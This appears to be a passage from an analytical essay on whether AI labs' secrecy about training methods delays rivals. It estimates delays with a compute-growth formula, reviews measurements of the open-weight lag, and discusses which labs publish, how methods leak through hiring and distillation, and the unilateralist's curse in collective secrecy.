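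A richer lab probably has an advantage in inventing methods. Most of an AI company's compute goes on experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas, including some that work only in large models. It can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek's do, after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek did invent MLA and GRPO, but modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google.

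Copying a leader's methods helps a follower catch up, but only to a limited extent. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to start a training run that might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if copying could give them the results. Leaders also copy followers, which is very easy when the follower publishes. Economists who study such spillovers estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. This measures something different, but the effect is far smaller than tenfold.

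AlphaFold 2 shows the limits of copying. RoseTTAFold, the academic near-copy, used perhaps half the compute and scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Training on a leader's outputs, or distillation, is the most promising of the three. Epoch AI guesses that it makes training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, and far more so on narrow ones. It cites Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. Distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, far fewer than pretraining takes. But distilled models can be weaker than their scores suggest, and a lab that wants a model to handle long tasks competently still has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

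Epoch AI treats reasoning models as the main exception, because they improved efficiency much more than most innovations. A breakthrough of that size could offset much of a tenfold gap, as long as the leader doesn't use it too. Epoch AI has also heard second-hand that Anthropic had a working reasoning model within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

This is a persuasive argument about who will lead, but a weaker argument that secrecy is pointless, because a follower can be dangerous without leading. A missing method can delay when a second lab, and then a tenth, can train a dangerous model, whether or not those labs also lack chips.

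### Converting efficiency into months

How long does a missing method postpone it? Suppose the method lets a lab get the same result with *k* times less compute, and suppose a follower's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. Without the method, the follower has to wait until its effective compute has grown *k*-fold. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so the wait is over when gᵗ = k, which gives

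t = ln k / ln g

For example, Cottier estimated that compute-optimal scaling cut the cost of a GPT-3-like model to about a third, so *k* is 3. If a follower's chips and spending give it five times as much compute each year and its methods don't improve, *g* is 5, and the delay is 1.10/1.61 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months. If its other methods also improve threefold a year, *g* is 15, and the delay is 1.10/2.71 = 0.41 years, or about 5 months.

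A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several such estimates. Epoch AI once calculated that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Another group found a factor of about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out at about 3.5 a year, but that annual rate is uncertain because all of the gain in their data came before the middle period.

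| Saving from the method | Delay if *g* = 2 | Delay if *g* = 5 | Delay if *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.7 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| 2.5 times | 16 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 19 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 17 months | 10 months |

The 2.5 in the table is the saving Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2. If the claim is right, a rival with none of the improvements that produced the saving would be four to seven months behind a rival with all of them, and one that has only read Moonshot's incomplete report would be somewhere in between.

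The column for *g* = 2 describes a lab that can't get many more chips. Its delay is the longest, so methods still matter when compute is short. A lab whose compute grows fast can soon use the extra compute to make up for a missing method, while one whose compute hardly grows has few other ways to improve. Export controls on chips therefore make secrecy more effective, and make a publishing lab's reports more valuable to the labs that the controls affect.

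The delays from a compute gap and a missing method also add up. With *g* at 15, having a tenth of the leader's compute puts a follower 10 months behind, and lacking a method worth a factor of 3 adds another 5 months. Compute accounts for two thirds of that lag, but publishing the method would still remove 5 months. The delays from several missing methods also add up if the methods' savings are independent, so lacking three methods, each worth a factor of 3, would put the follower 15 months behind.

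For a single method that only saves compute, the formula also gives the longest delay that secrecy can cause. Even if every lab kept compute-optimal scaling secret forever, a follower with *g* at 15 would reach any given capability only 5 months later. Publication may come too late to help it with the first such capability. If a lab publishes the method after 4 months and the follower then needs 3 months for a training run, the follower reaches the capability in month 7, when growth alone could already have got it there. The method helps with its next model instead.

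### Methods that make something new possible

The formula assumes that more compute can substitute for the method, but sometimes it can't, at least not within any budget a lab could have. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5, its largest model without reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, scored about 37% on the 2024 AIME competition. R1 scored 80% and almost certainly used much less compute. Nobody knows how many times larger GPT-4.5 would have had to be to match R1, and it may be that no size would have been enough. In that case, *k* and the formula's delay are both infinite, and the real delay is the time until the follower finds the method or reads about it. For reasoning models, that wait lasted at least ten months before OpenAI's launch and only weeks to months after it.

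Many methods fall between these extremes because their value depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the benefit of the transformer at 10 to 50 times in large models, while multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model is running, does not make training more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of size in more detail by comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017. In very small models, which take about 10¹⁵ operations to train, all the innovations tested improved efficiency by a combined factor of only 7.9, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for a decade of progress in language models.

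They attribute much of the difference to scale. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from compute-optimal scaling. Dozens of smaller improvements contribute little. If progress is really this concentrated, most secrets are worth little, but an occasional one is worth more than all the others together, and its value grows with the leader's compute. A small follower that tries such a method might see almost no benefit and drop it.

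Both of those big methods came from labs that published them. The formula works reasonably well for the ordinary improvements that labs find every month, but it isn't useful for a future breakthrough as big as the transformer.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-closed lag is the most direct measurement of how long followers take, and several groups track it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model then available with earlier models, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It drew random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated the index for each sample, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months under this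 lenient test, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives more recent figures, from 3 December. He takes an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

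The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. It tested the model in five areas and used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 200 points higher on the resulting scale has three times the odds of solving a given task.

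| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on a general index, averaged over five months | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas | 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |

Mozilla's number comes from data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete in half of their attempts. At any moment, closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones do. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so a factor of 1.74 equals a lag of 4.4 months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that this compares models running on rented servers. Few people who download Kimi K3 could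 run it, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index.

The lag seems to be longer on dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short hacking tasks and seven months on longer simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which in October was the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

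Some of the disagreement probably comes from developers tuning their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them a little. CAISI relied partly on its own tests and placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, while DeepSeek had presented it as comparable to newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap while CAISI shows a growing one.

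### Why this isn't the time a method takes to spread

Several things can change scores without any method spreading, so a four-month lag in scores doesn't necessarily mean that secrets last four months.

Distillation shortens a follower's delay because it raises the follower's scores without passing on the leader's methods. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind overall, closer in post-training and further behind in pretraining, and that distillation from Claude was part of the reason. If so, pretraining methods were spreading more slowly than the six-month overall lag suggests.

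A shortage of compute lengthens a follower's delay. By the formula, a lab that knew all the leader's methods but had a tenth of its compute would be 10 months behind with *g* at 15. The actual lag is shorter, so followers must be making up some of the difference through distillation or their own ideas, or the compute gap between the models being compared must be smaller than tenfold.

Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres and can read every report that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish. Yet its model Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have put many of its chips into Ergo, but the comparison suggests that a follower's delay depends a good deal on data and experience that no report contains, and not only on chips and published methods.

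None of these measures count unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. He puts the delay for R1 at 130 days, but OpenAI had been working on the method for at least fourteen months by the time R1 was released. The measures can also overstate the delay, since GRPO was public long before any open model used it to reach a comparable score.

The timing of releases also affects the measured lag. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 a month later, only because time had passed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind at its release in July. Moonshot therefore reduced its lag by a month without pretraining a new model. A change of a few weeks in any of these figures is almost no evidence about whether secrets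 are leaking faster.

### How fast catching up gets cheaper

The threefold annual improvement used above is in dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve through better methods. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. The post is mainly about catch-up progress, which is the kind that matters to followers.

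Its method is to pick a score, find the models that reach it with less and less compute over time, and fit a line to them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year if one takes the median of the lines for different scores, or 60-fold if one combines them another way. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold in the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Critics in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this estimate was too high because later models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, and some may have seen the questions in training. Later models also spend more compute on reasoning when they answer, which the count of training compute doesn't include. Some of the lines start from models such as Grok that were inefficient for their size, which makes later models look better, although the author found steep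 declines in groups without them. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had raised some of these objections, still agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, since that estimate came from pretraining alone.

Other attempts have had the same trouble. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It estimated that the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, perhaps more than tenfold, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

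One pair of models in Epoch AI's data offers evidence for both sides. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the capabilities index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used an eleventh of the compute, a much faster drop than threefold a year. But the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and if Moonshot trained on the outputs of larger models, the estimate leaves out the compute used to produce them. In that case, a lab without access to such models couldn't have matched the result with Moonshot's methods alone.

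Epoch AI also suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If that's right, publishing labs reveal less than their long chapters on architecture suggest, because data is the main thing their reports omit. A follower can get some of the missing data by distillation, which secrecy about methods doesn't prevent.

The dispute over how fast methods improve affects the formula's result less than the size of the numbers suggests. If a follower's compute grows fivefold a year and its other methods improve threefold, lacking a method worth a factor of 3 delays it by 5 months. The delay is 3 months if its other methods improve 16-fold a year, and a little over 2 months if they improve 60-fold. These higher rates probably overstate how fast an isolated follower would move, since they include gains from distillation.

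Missing methods matter much more for groups with small budgets. Take a capability that costs $100 million to train today. If better methods cut that cost threefold a year, and we ignore cheaper chips, it falls to $1 million in just over four years. At 16-fold a year this takes 20 months, and at 60-fold about 13. A group that only wants to use the capability can get it sooner if someone releases the weights of a model that has it.

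## What happens if one publishing lab stops

A lab can save its rivals several months by publishing a method that cuts compute by two-thirds. A closed lab might therefore hope that DeepSeek, the best-known publishing lab, will eventually stop publishing. How much that would help depends on who else would publish and how methods spread when nobody does.

### Who else publishes

DeepSeek has plenty of possible replacements. The table shows the main ones in late 2026 and what each has made public besides weights.

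| Developer | Open-weight models | Published besides weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Detailed reports and some code |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5, GLM-5.3 | A technical report on GLM-5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | A report on Qwen3 that gives few settings |
| MiniMax | M1, M3 | A report on M1, including its learning algorithm |
| Xiaomi | MiMo series | Reports on earlier MiMo models |
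| Mistral | Magistral Small | A paper on its reinforcement learning |
| Nvidia | Nemotron series | Reports and much of the data |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | Data, code and intermediate copies of the model |
| IFM | K2-Horizon | Data, code and training logs |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | No training recipe for Muse Spark |

Amazon released the weights of Ergo around the start of December, joining the open-weight labs. ByteDance keeps its best models closed but co-wrote the DAPO paper, so a company can publish methods without releasing its best weights.

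DeepSeek looks fairly easy to replace as a publisher of learning algorithms. After it published GRPO in February 2024, at least three other groups published improved versions within a year and a half: the DAPO team in March 2025, MiniMax in June and Alibaba in July. MiniMax's version keeps the rare tokens that GRPO's limit would drop from an update, and caps their influence instead. Alibaba's version measures the change in probability of a whole answer rather than of each token, which the company found more stable for mixture-of-experts models. All three groups started from GRPO, though, so this is better evidence that others could continue DeepSeek's work than that they would have begun it.

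Far fewer labs publish their data recipes. Ai2 and IFM release theirs, Nvidia releases part of its own, and the Chinese labs closest to the frontier describe their data only in outline. If IFM stopped, no lab with a model as strong as K2-Horizon would be publishing the programs that produced its training text.

Some of the possible replacements might also stop publishing for the same reason as DeepSeek. Five of the ten developers in the table are Chinese, like DeepSeek, and answer to the same government. If Beijing told DeepSeek to stop publishing, it would probably tell them too. The best remaining open-weight models would then come from the United States. One of these, Ergo, trailed the closed leaders at its release by nearly four months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did at its own.

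Several American start-ups want to fill that gap. Kate Clark and Sam Schechner described them in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in August 2026. Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab had released open-weight models in July, and Reflection AI, which had raised more than $2 billion, expected to release its first by the end of the year. Nvidia had invested in all three. Outside Nvidia and the companies it backs, the reporters found few other start-ups and investors who were reluctant to fund them. Joe Floyd, an early investor in the start-up Arcee AI, said other investors had told him they didn't want such a company to succeed because it would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

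### What happened when Meta stopped

Meta stopped publishing for a while, which makes it a rough test of the argument. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, says the Llama series began in February 2023 and gave Meta influence over other developers, even while rivals earned more by selling access. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but a year later he published a letter saying Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025).

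When Meta released the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported a large gain in training efficiency without explaining how to reproduce it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company had spent nine months improving its architecture, optimisation and data, and could now match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, followed in July, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* again lists the architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

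Meta began releasing weights again in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that, according to Hugging Face (2026), it distilled from its larger Muse model. Two months later, it released Muse Spark Open without a training recipe. Meta now releases the weights of some of its models again, but it hasn't resumed publishing its methods on the scale it did with Llama 3.

Other labs more than made up for Meta's missing models. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases lists no Meta model between Llama 3.1, in July 2024, and Muse Spark Open. It leaves out Llama 4 but includes eleven models from six other developers, including OpenAI, in that period. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Less than two months later, Raschka gave that position to Amazon's Ergo.

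Meta's retreat also brought in at least one new developer. Arcee hadn't planned to build its own general-purpose models, but its co-founder Mark McQuade told the Journal that he saw an opportunity when Meta seemed to be turning away from Llama. With about 30 staff and a budget of roughly $20 million, the company pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips. The model is much smaller than the leading models and trails them on many tests, so Arcee replaced Meta as a source of American open weights but didn't get as close to the frontier as Meta had.

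Meta's withdrawal was an easy test for the weakest-link argument, because DeepSeek and Alibaba already had strong open models. It gives us little evidence about what would happen if the last capable publisher stopped, and better evidence about models than about methods. Llama 4 Maverick was a year old when Muse Spark came out, and Meta may have got much of its tenfold saving from techniques that Chinese labs had already described. But Meta also said that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. If that's right, some of what Meta learned in those nine months is still private, and no other lab's release has replaced it.

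### Alibaba's partial retreat

Alibaba has been less consistent than DeepSeek or Meta. In 2025 it released the weights of most of its Qwen models but withheld those of its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. But that August, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, listed Qwen3.8-Max with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash among the models that had put China ahead in open weights. If Reuters classified it correctly, Alibaba released the weights of a top-tier model within months of those signs.

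Alibaba may be explaining less about its methods even when it releases weights. Lambert's list of open models that researchers use cites papers for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but only a blog post for Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. This is weak evidence, since Alibaba could still publish a paper later.

Losing Alibaba's Qwen weights might slow the spread of methods more than losing its papers. The DAPO team ran its experiments on one Qwen model, DeepSeek distilled R1 into several, and IFM copied the layer sizes of three. Researchers who want to compare learning algorithms need a common starting point, and they have often used Qwen. They could switch to another family of models, but would have to repeat some earlier experiments to know whether the results still held.

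### Why labs publish

Whether a lab can be replaced depends on how many others have reasons to publish, and on whether those reasons survive success.

Recruiting is the reason for publishing that applies most directly to methods. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing papers, that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that a company earns respect by giving things away. For a young lab that can't match American salaries, publishing is a cheap way to attract good researchers. But closed labs recruit very well without publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic pay better and can offer far more chips to experiment with. As a publishing lab gets richer, it can also recruit with higher pay and more chips, and it loses more with each method it gives away.

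A new lab also publishes to show that it can build good models. McQuade said Arcee had trained Trinity Large mostly to prove that it could do so with so little money. When customers have never heard of a company, a model that anyone can download and test is more convincing than a claim on its website. DeepSeek had much less need to prove itself this way once it was famous.

Some companies release models to make something else they sell more valuable. Economists call two products complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. Lambert lists this among the reasons big companies support open models. It fits Nvidia especially well, since anyone who downloads a free model needs chips to run it. In July 2026 Nvidia signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. This motive wouldn't weaken if Nemotron reached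 the frontier, because Nvidia would still sell chips. But its largest customers include the closed labs, which it may not want to undercut too much.

Meta used to have a similar reason. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could release Llama because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta first sold access alongside Muse Spark 1.1, and the licence for Muse Spark Open protects that new business. According to Lambert, companies that host the model for others need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass $20 million in revenue. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model, but two months later the licence for GLM-5.3 required a security review for companies above $10 billion. These conditions restrict what companies do with the weights, but rivals can still read a report and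 use its ideas.

Zuckerberg also argued in 2024 that outside developers would improve Meta's models and build tools for them, and to some extent they did. The Journal's reporters say that much of the American open-model industry developed around Llama. Outside developers help a lab near the frontier less, because few of them can afford to test ideas on models as large as the lab's, while its closest rivals can use its published methods immediately.

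Zuckerberg gave his most recent reasons in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The main one is political. He thinks people are safest when many of them have powerful AI systems that can check one another, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to keep their best models to themselves. Nolan suggests more commercial motives, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and supporting open models gave it a way to stand out and a claim on government support. In the same essay, Zuckerberg asked the US government to relax restrictions on training data, so he had something to gain from presenting Meta as the American answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

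The essay also gives a good reason not to publish methods. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this should be reluctant to explain its training methods, whether or not it releases the weights of its older models. He promised to resume releasing "some" open-source models, and Meta's independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them, so the board may be the one to decide the next time Meta stops.

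Governments have their own reasons for wanting labs to publish. In 2025 both the White House, in its AI Action Plan, and China's State Council, in its plan for spreading AI through the economy, called for support for open models. The Straits Times reports that by August 2026 the Trump administration had told developers it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. A country whose labs are behind has more to gain from openness than one whose labs are ahead, because its companies can learn from one another and win foreign users while revealing little that the leader doesn't already know. If Chinese labs took the lead, Beijing might become less willing to have them publish technical reports.

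Releasing weights alone can satisfy most of these motives. A free model sells chips, wins users and pleases politicians even if nobody knows how its developer trained it. Only recruiting and scientific reputation really depend on explaining the method, and both matter less to a lab that is already rich and famous. As publishing labs approach the frontier, I expect many to follow Meta and keep releasing weights while saying less about training. Newer labs with something to prove could then take over publishing methods, but they would be further behind the frontier.

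### Talk, hiring and theft

Methods also spread without anyone publishing them, because researchers gossip and change jobs. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between rich and poor labs, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral. Shlegeris says researchers at AI companies sometimes tell him, unprompted, things that sound like important trade secrets. He often hears about one company from friends at another, and thinks some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

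This is part of the background to his May 2026 estimate that inside information is worth about 2.5 months. He compared joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months later, and asked how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as the job. His answer was close to the median view of the company staff he asked, though he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

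Shlegeris was judging what would help him make AI safer, so his number doesn't measure how long a rival needs to copy a method. He considers algorithms and architecture the least important kind of inside information for his purpose. A trick that cut training costs by two thirds might be very valuable to DeepSeek but almost useless to him. He also already hears gossip that most outsiders don't, so someone without his contacts would gain more from a job at a lab. Employees don't know everything either. He guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive, and only for one company. His comments on leaks are more useful than the number for the weakest-link argument.

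Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why leaks are so hard to prevent. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and watch for anyone copying a very large file. Methods aren't kept in one place, and the most valuable ones are often the easiest to pass on, because they are short and work in many models. The experts the researchers consulted thought that human routes, such as careless conversation or spying through personal contacts, were highly feasible for every level of attacker considered, from the weakest attackers to the most capable states. A lab also has to protect its weights, since anyone who steals them can work out some of the methods behind them.

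The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the research so that few people know a whole method. The researchers describe five levels of protection:

- At the two lowest levels, a lab mostly needs the ordinary security practices of a well-run company.
- At the third, it formally classifies its information, separates its networks and watches for disloyal staff. The researchers think leading labs could probably start on this now.
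- At the two highest, it needs the isolated buildings and travel restrictions mentioned earlier, perhaps with government help and years of preparation.

These are judgements about what could happen, not counts of thefts, and the study doesn't say which methods deserve such protection. It does show that not publishing a method is only a small part of keeping it secret. If DeepSeek stopped publishing but left its researchers free to talk and change jobs, other Chinese labs would probably still learn much of what it knew.

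Gossip and hiring don't spread a method as widely as a paper does, though. A researcher who leaves DeepSeek for Moonshot takes the method to one lab, which may then keep it quiet. A paper is available to Moonshot, Mistral, every university and anyone else on the same day. Without publication, well-connected labs might get a method a month or two late, while a small team in a country with no AI industry might not get it until someone wrote it down. For someone worried about how many groups can train a dangerous model, the small team's longer delay could matter more than the delay at the strongest labs.

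### Copying capabilities through distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, lets a lab catch up without learning the other lab's method. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. The accusation is based on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) mentions the accusation against DeepSeek but includes no reply from the company.

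If the numbers are right, distillation would have helped the three companies by very different amounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. It cites Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. If DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were about as long as MiniMax's, it would have obtained only about 1 billion tokens. That might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill, but it can't explain much of what DeepSeek's large models can do.

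Companies disagree about whether distilling another company's model is wrong. Chan reports that the Trump administration has promised to act against Chinese companies that distil American models, while Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Closed labs can respond by offering their strongest models only to selected customers or to nobody. That costs them sales, and it wouldn't stop anyone from distilling open-weight models, whose owners can't see who is using them.

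Distillation can be better or worse for a closed lab than a leak, depending on why the lab keeps its method secret. A rival that trains on Claude's answers doesn't learn Anthropic's methods, so it has to train on the next model's answers when that model comes out. But if the lab kept the method secret to keep a dangerous ability rare, it has failed as soon as a distilled model has that ability. Shlegeris suspects that open-weight models owe a lot to distillation, and that their developers are further behind in algorithms than you would guess from their models' scores.

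### How long until the next route opens

If DeepSeek stopped publishing, a method it would have published would stay secret only until it spread some other way. Suppose DeepSeek would have published in month 6. If Moonshot publishes the same method in month 8, DeepSeek's silence has delayed other labs by at most two months. If a researcher takes the method to Z.ai in month 7, the silence has delayed Z.ai by only one month. If Anthropic already had the method, the silence hasn't delayed it at all.

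The replacement can be a different method. A lab that didn't know about DeepSeek's latent attention could save memory with the design Moonshot uses in most of Kimi K3's layers, or make do with grouped-query attention and more chips.

In general, one lab's decision to stop publishing would probably do little to keep architectures secret. DeepSeek would have to stop releasing weights as well as papers, because anyone can work out a model's architecture from the files needed to run it. Learning algorithms are easier to hide, since the weights don't reveal them, but many labs work on them and several have published improvements. When customers can see a new ability, such as o1's long reasoning, every capable rival has a reason to look for the method. In o1's case, two labs published on the same day.

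The delay could be much longer for a method that only makes training cheaper, because DeepSeek's competitors might notice only that it was charging less. They couldn't tell whether it had a better algorithm, cheaper electricity or an owner willing to lose money. They would most likely find out through gossip, so the length of the delay would depend largely on how many people knew about the method.

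It can be just as hard for outsiders to learn what doesn't work. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that just scaling up reinforcement learning on long agent tasks wouldn't produce enormous gains in capability. A company can't sell a disappointing result and has little reason to publish one, so its rivals may keep using compute on the same idea until they discover the problem themselves. Publishing labs do report some failures, as DeepSeek did in the R1 paper. If DeepSeek published less, other labs could lose more by repeating failed experiments than by missing its inventions.

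A method that helps only in very large models would also spread slowly, because few labs can afford the experiments needed to find it or to check a rumour about it. If only one publishing lab could run tests at that scale, other publishing labs couldn't easily replace it.

Data recipes and training environments are difficult to pass on because they involve so much detail. A researcher can explain compute-optimal scaling in a short conversation, but not the filtering rules for 30 trillion tokens or the workings of a million simulated workplaces. Someone who moves to another lab remembers the general approach and has to rebuild the rest. Moonshot has described how it makes environments in more detail than other labs near the frontier, though it keeps the resulting datasets private. Without that description, a capable rival could well have needed longer to work out a similar system than the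 two months between the R1 paper and the DAPO team's fixes.

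## What collective secrecy would need

If DeepSeek stopped publishing, other labs would probably describe most of the same methods before long. To keep a method secret for years, someone would have to persuade or force every lab that has it to stay silent. The last premise of the weakest-link argument is that nobody can stop the publishing lab. That is false for any single lab. Beijing, for example, could order DeepSeek to stop tomorrow. The premise is much more plausible if it refers to all the publishing labs together.

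### One mistaken lab among seven

Suppose seven labs have the same method and all of them want what is best for the world. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all seven judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or 48%. So the chance that at least one lab publishes is 52%. For *N* labs that each err independently with probability *p*, it is

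P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Similarly, in an auction, the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. The group's average opinion about publishing may be right, but the most optimistic member decides what happens, and that member's opinion tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

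| Labs with the method | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes | Chance that a majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 79% | Less than 0.01% |

To bring the risk for seven labs back down to 10%, each would have to err only 1.5% of the time. The figures in the table are for labs that err independently, but labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If they all made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 10% however many labs there were, and a majority would also be wrong 10% of the time.

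Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the labs to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is awkward when the dispute is about disclosure, because a lab can't ask its rivals whether a training method is safe to publish without revealing the method to them.

A lab could also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what it should believe if it were the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where an action is as likely to be good as bad, and each party's estimate has random errors as large as the typical variation in the true value. A party deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. The labs don't need to communicate to do this, but each has to know roughly how many others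 have the method. OpenAI apparently misjudged that number for reasoning models, if Shlegeris's second-hand account is right.

The last remedy is for each lab to keep its own opinion but defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. Publication shouldn't require unanimity. If any of seven labs could veto it, and each independently made a wrong objection 10% of the time, a harmless and useful safety result would stay secret 52% of the time.

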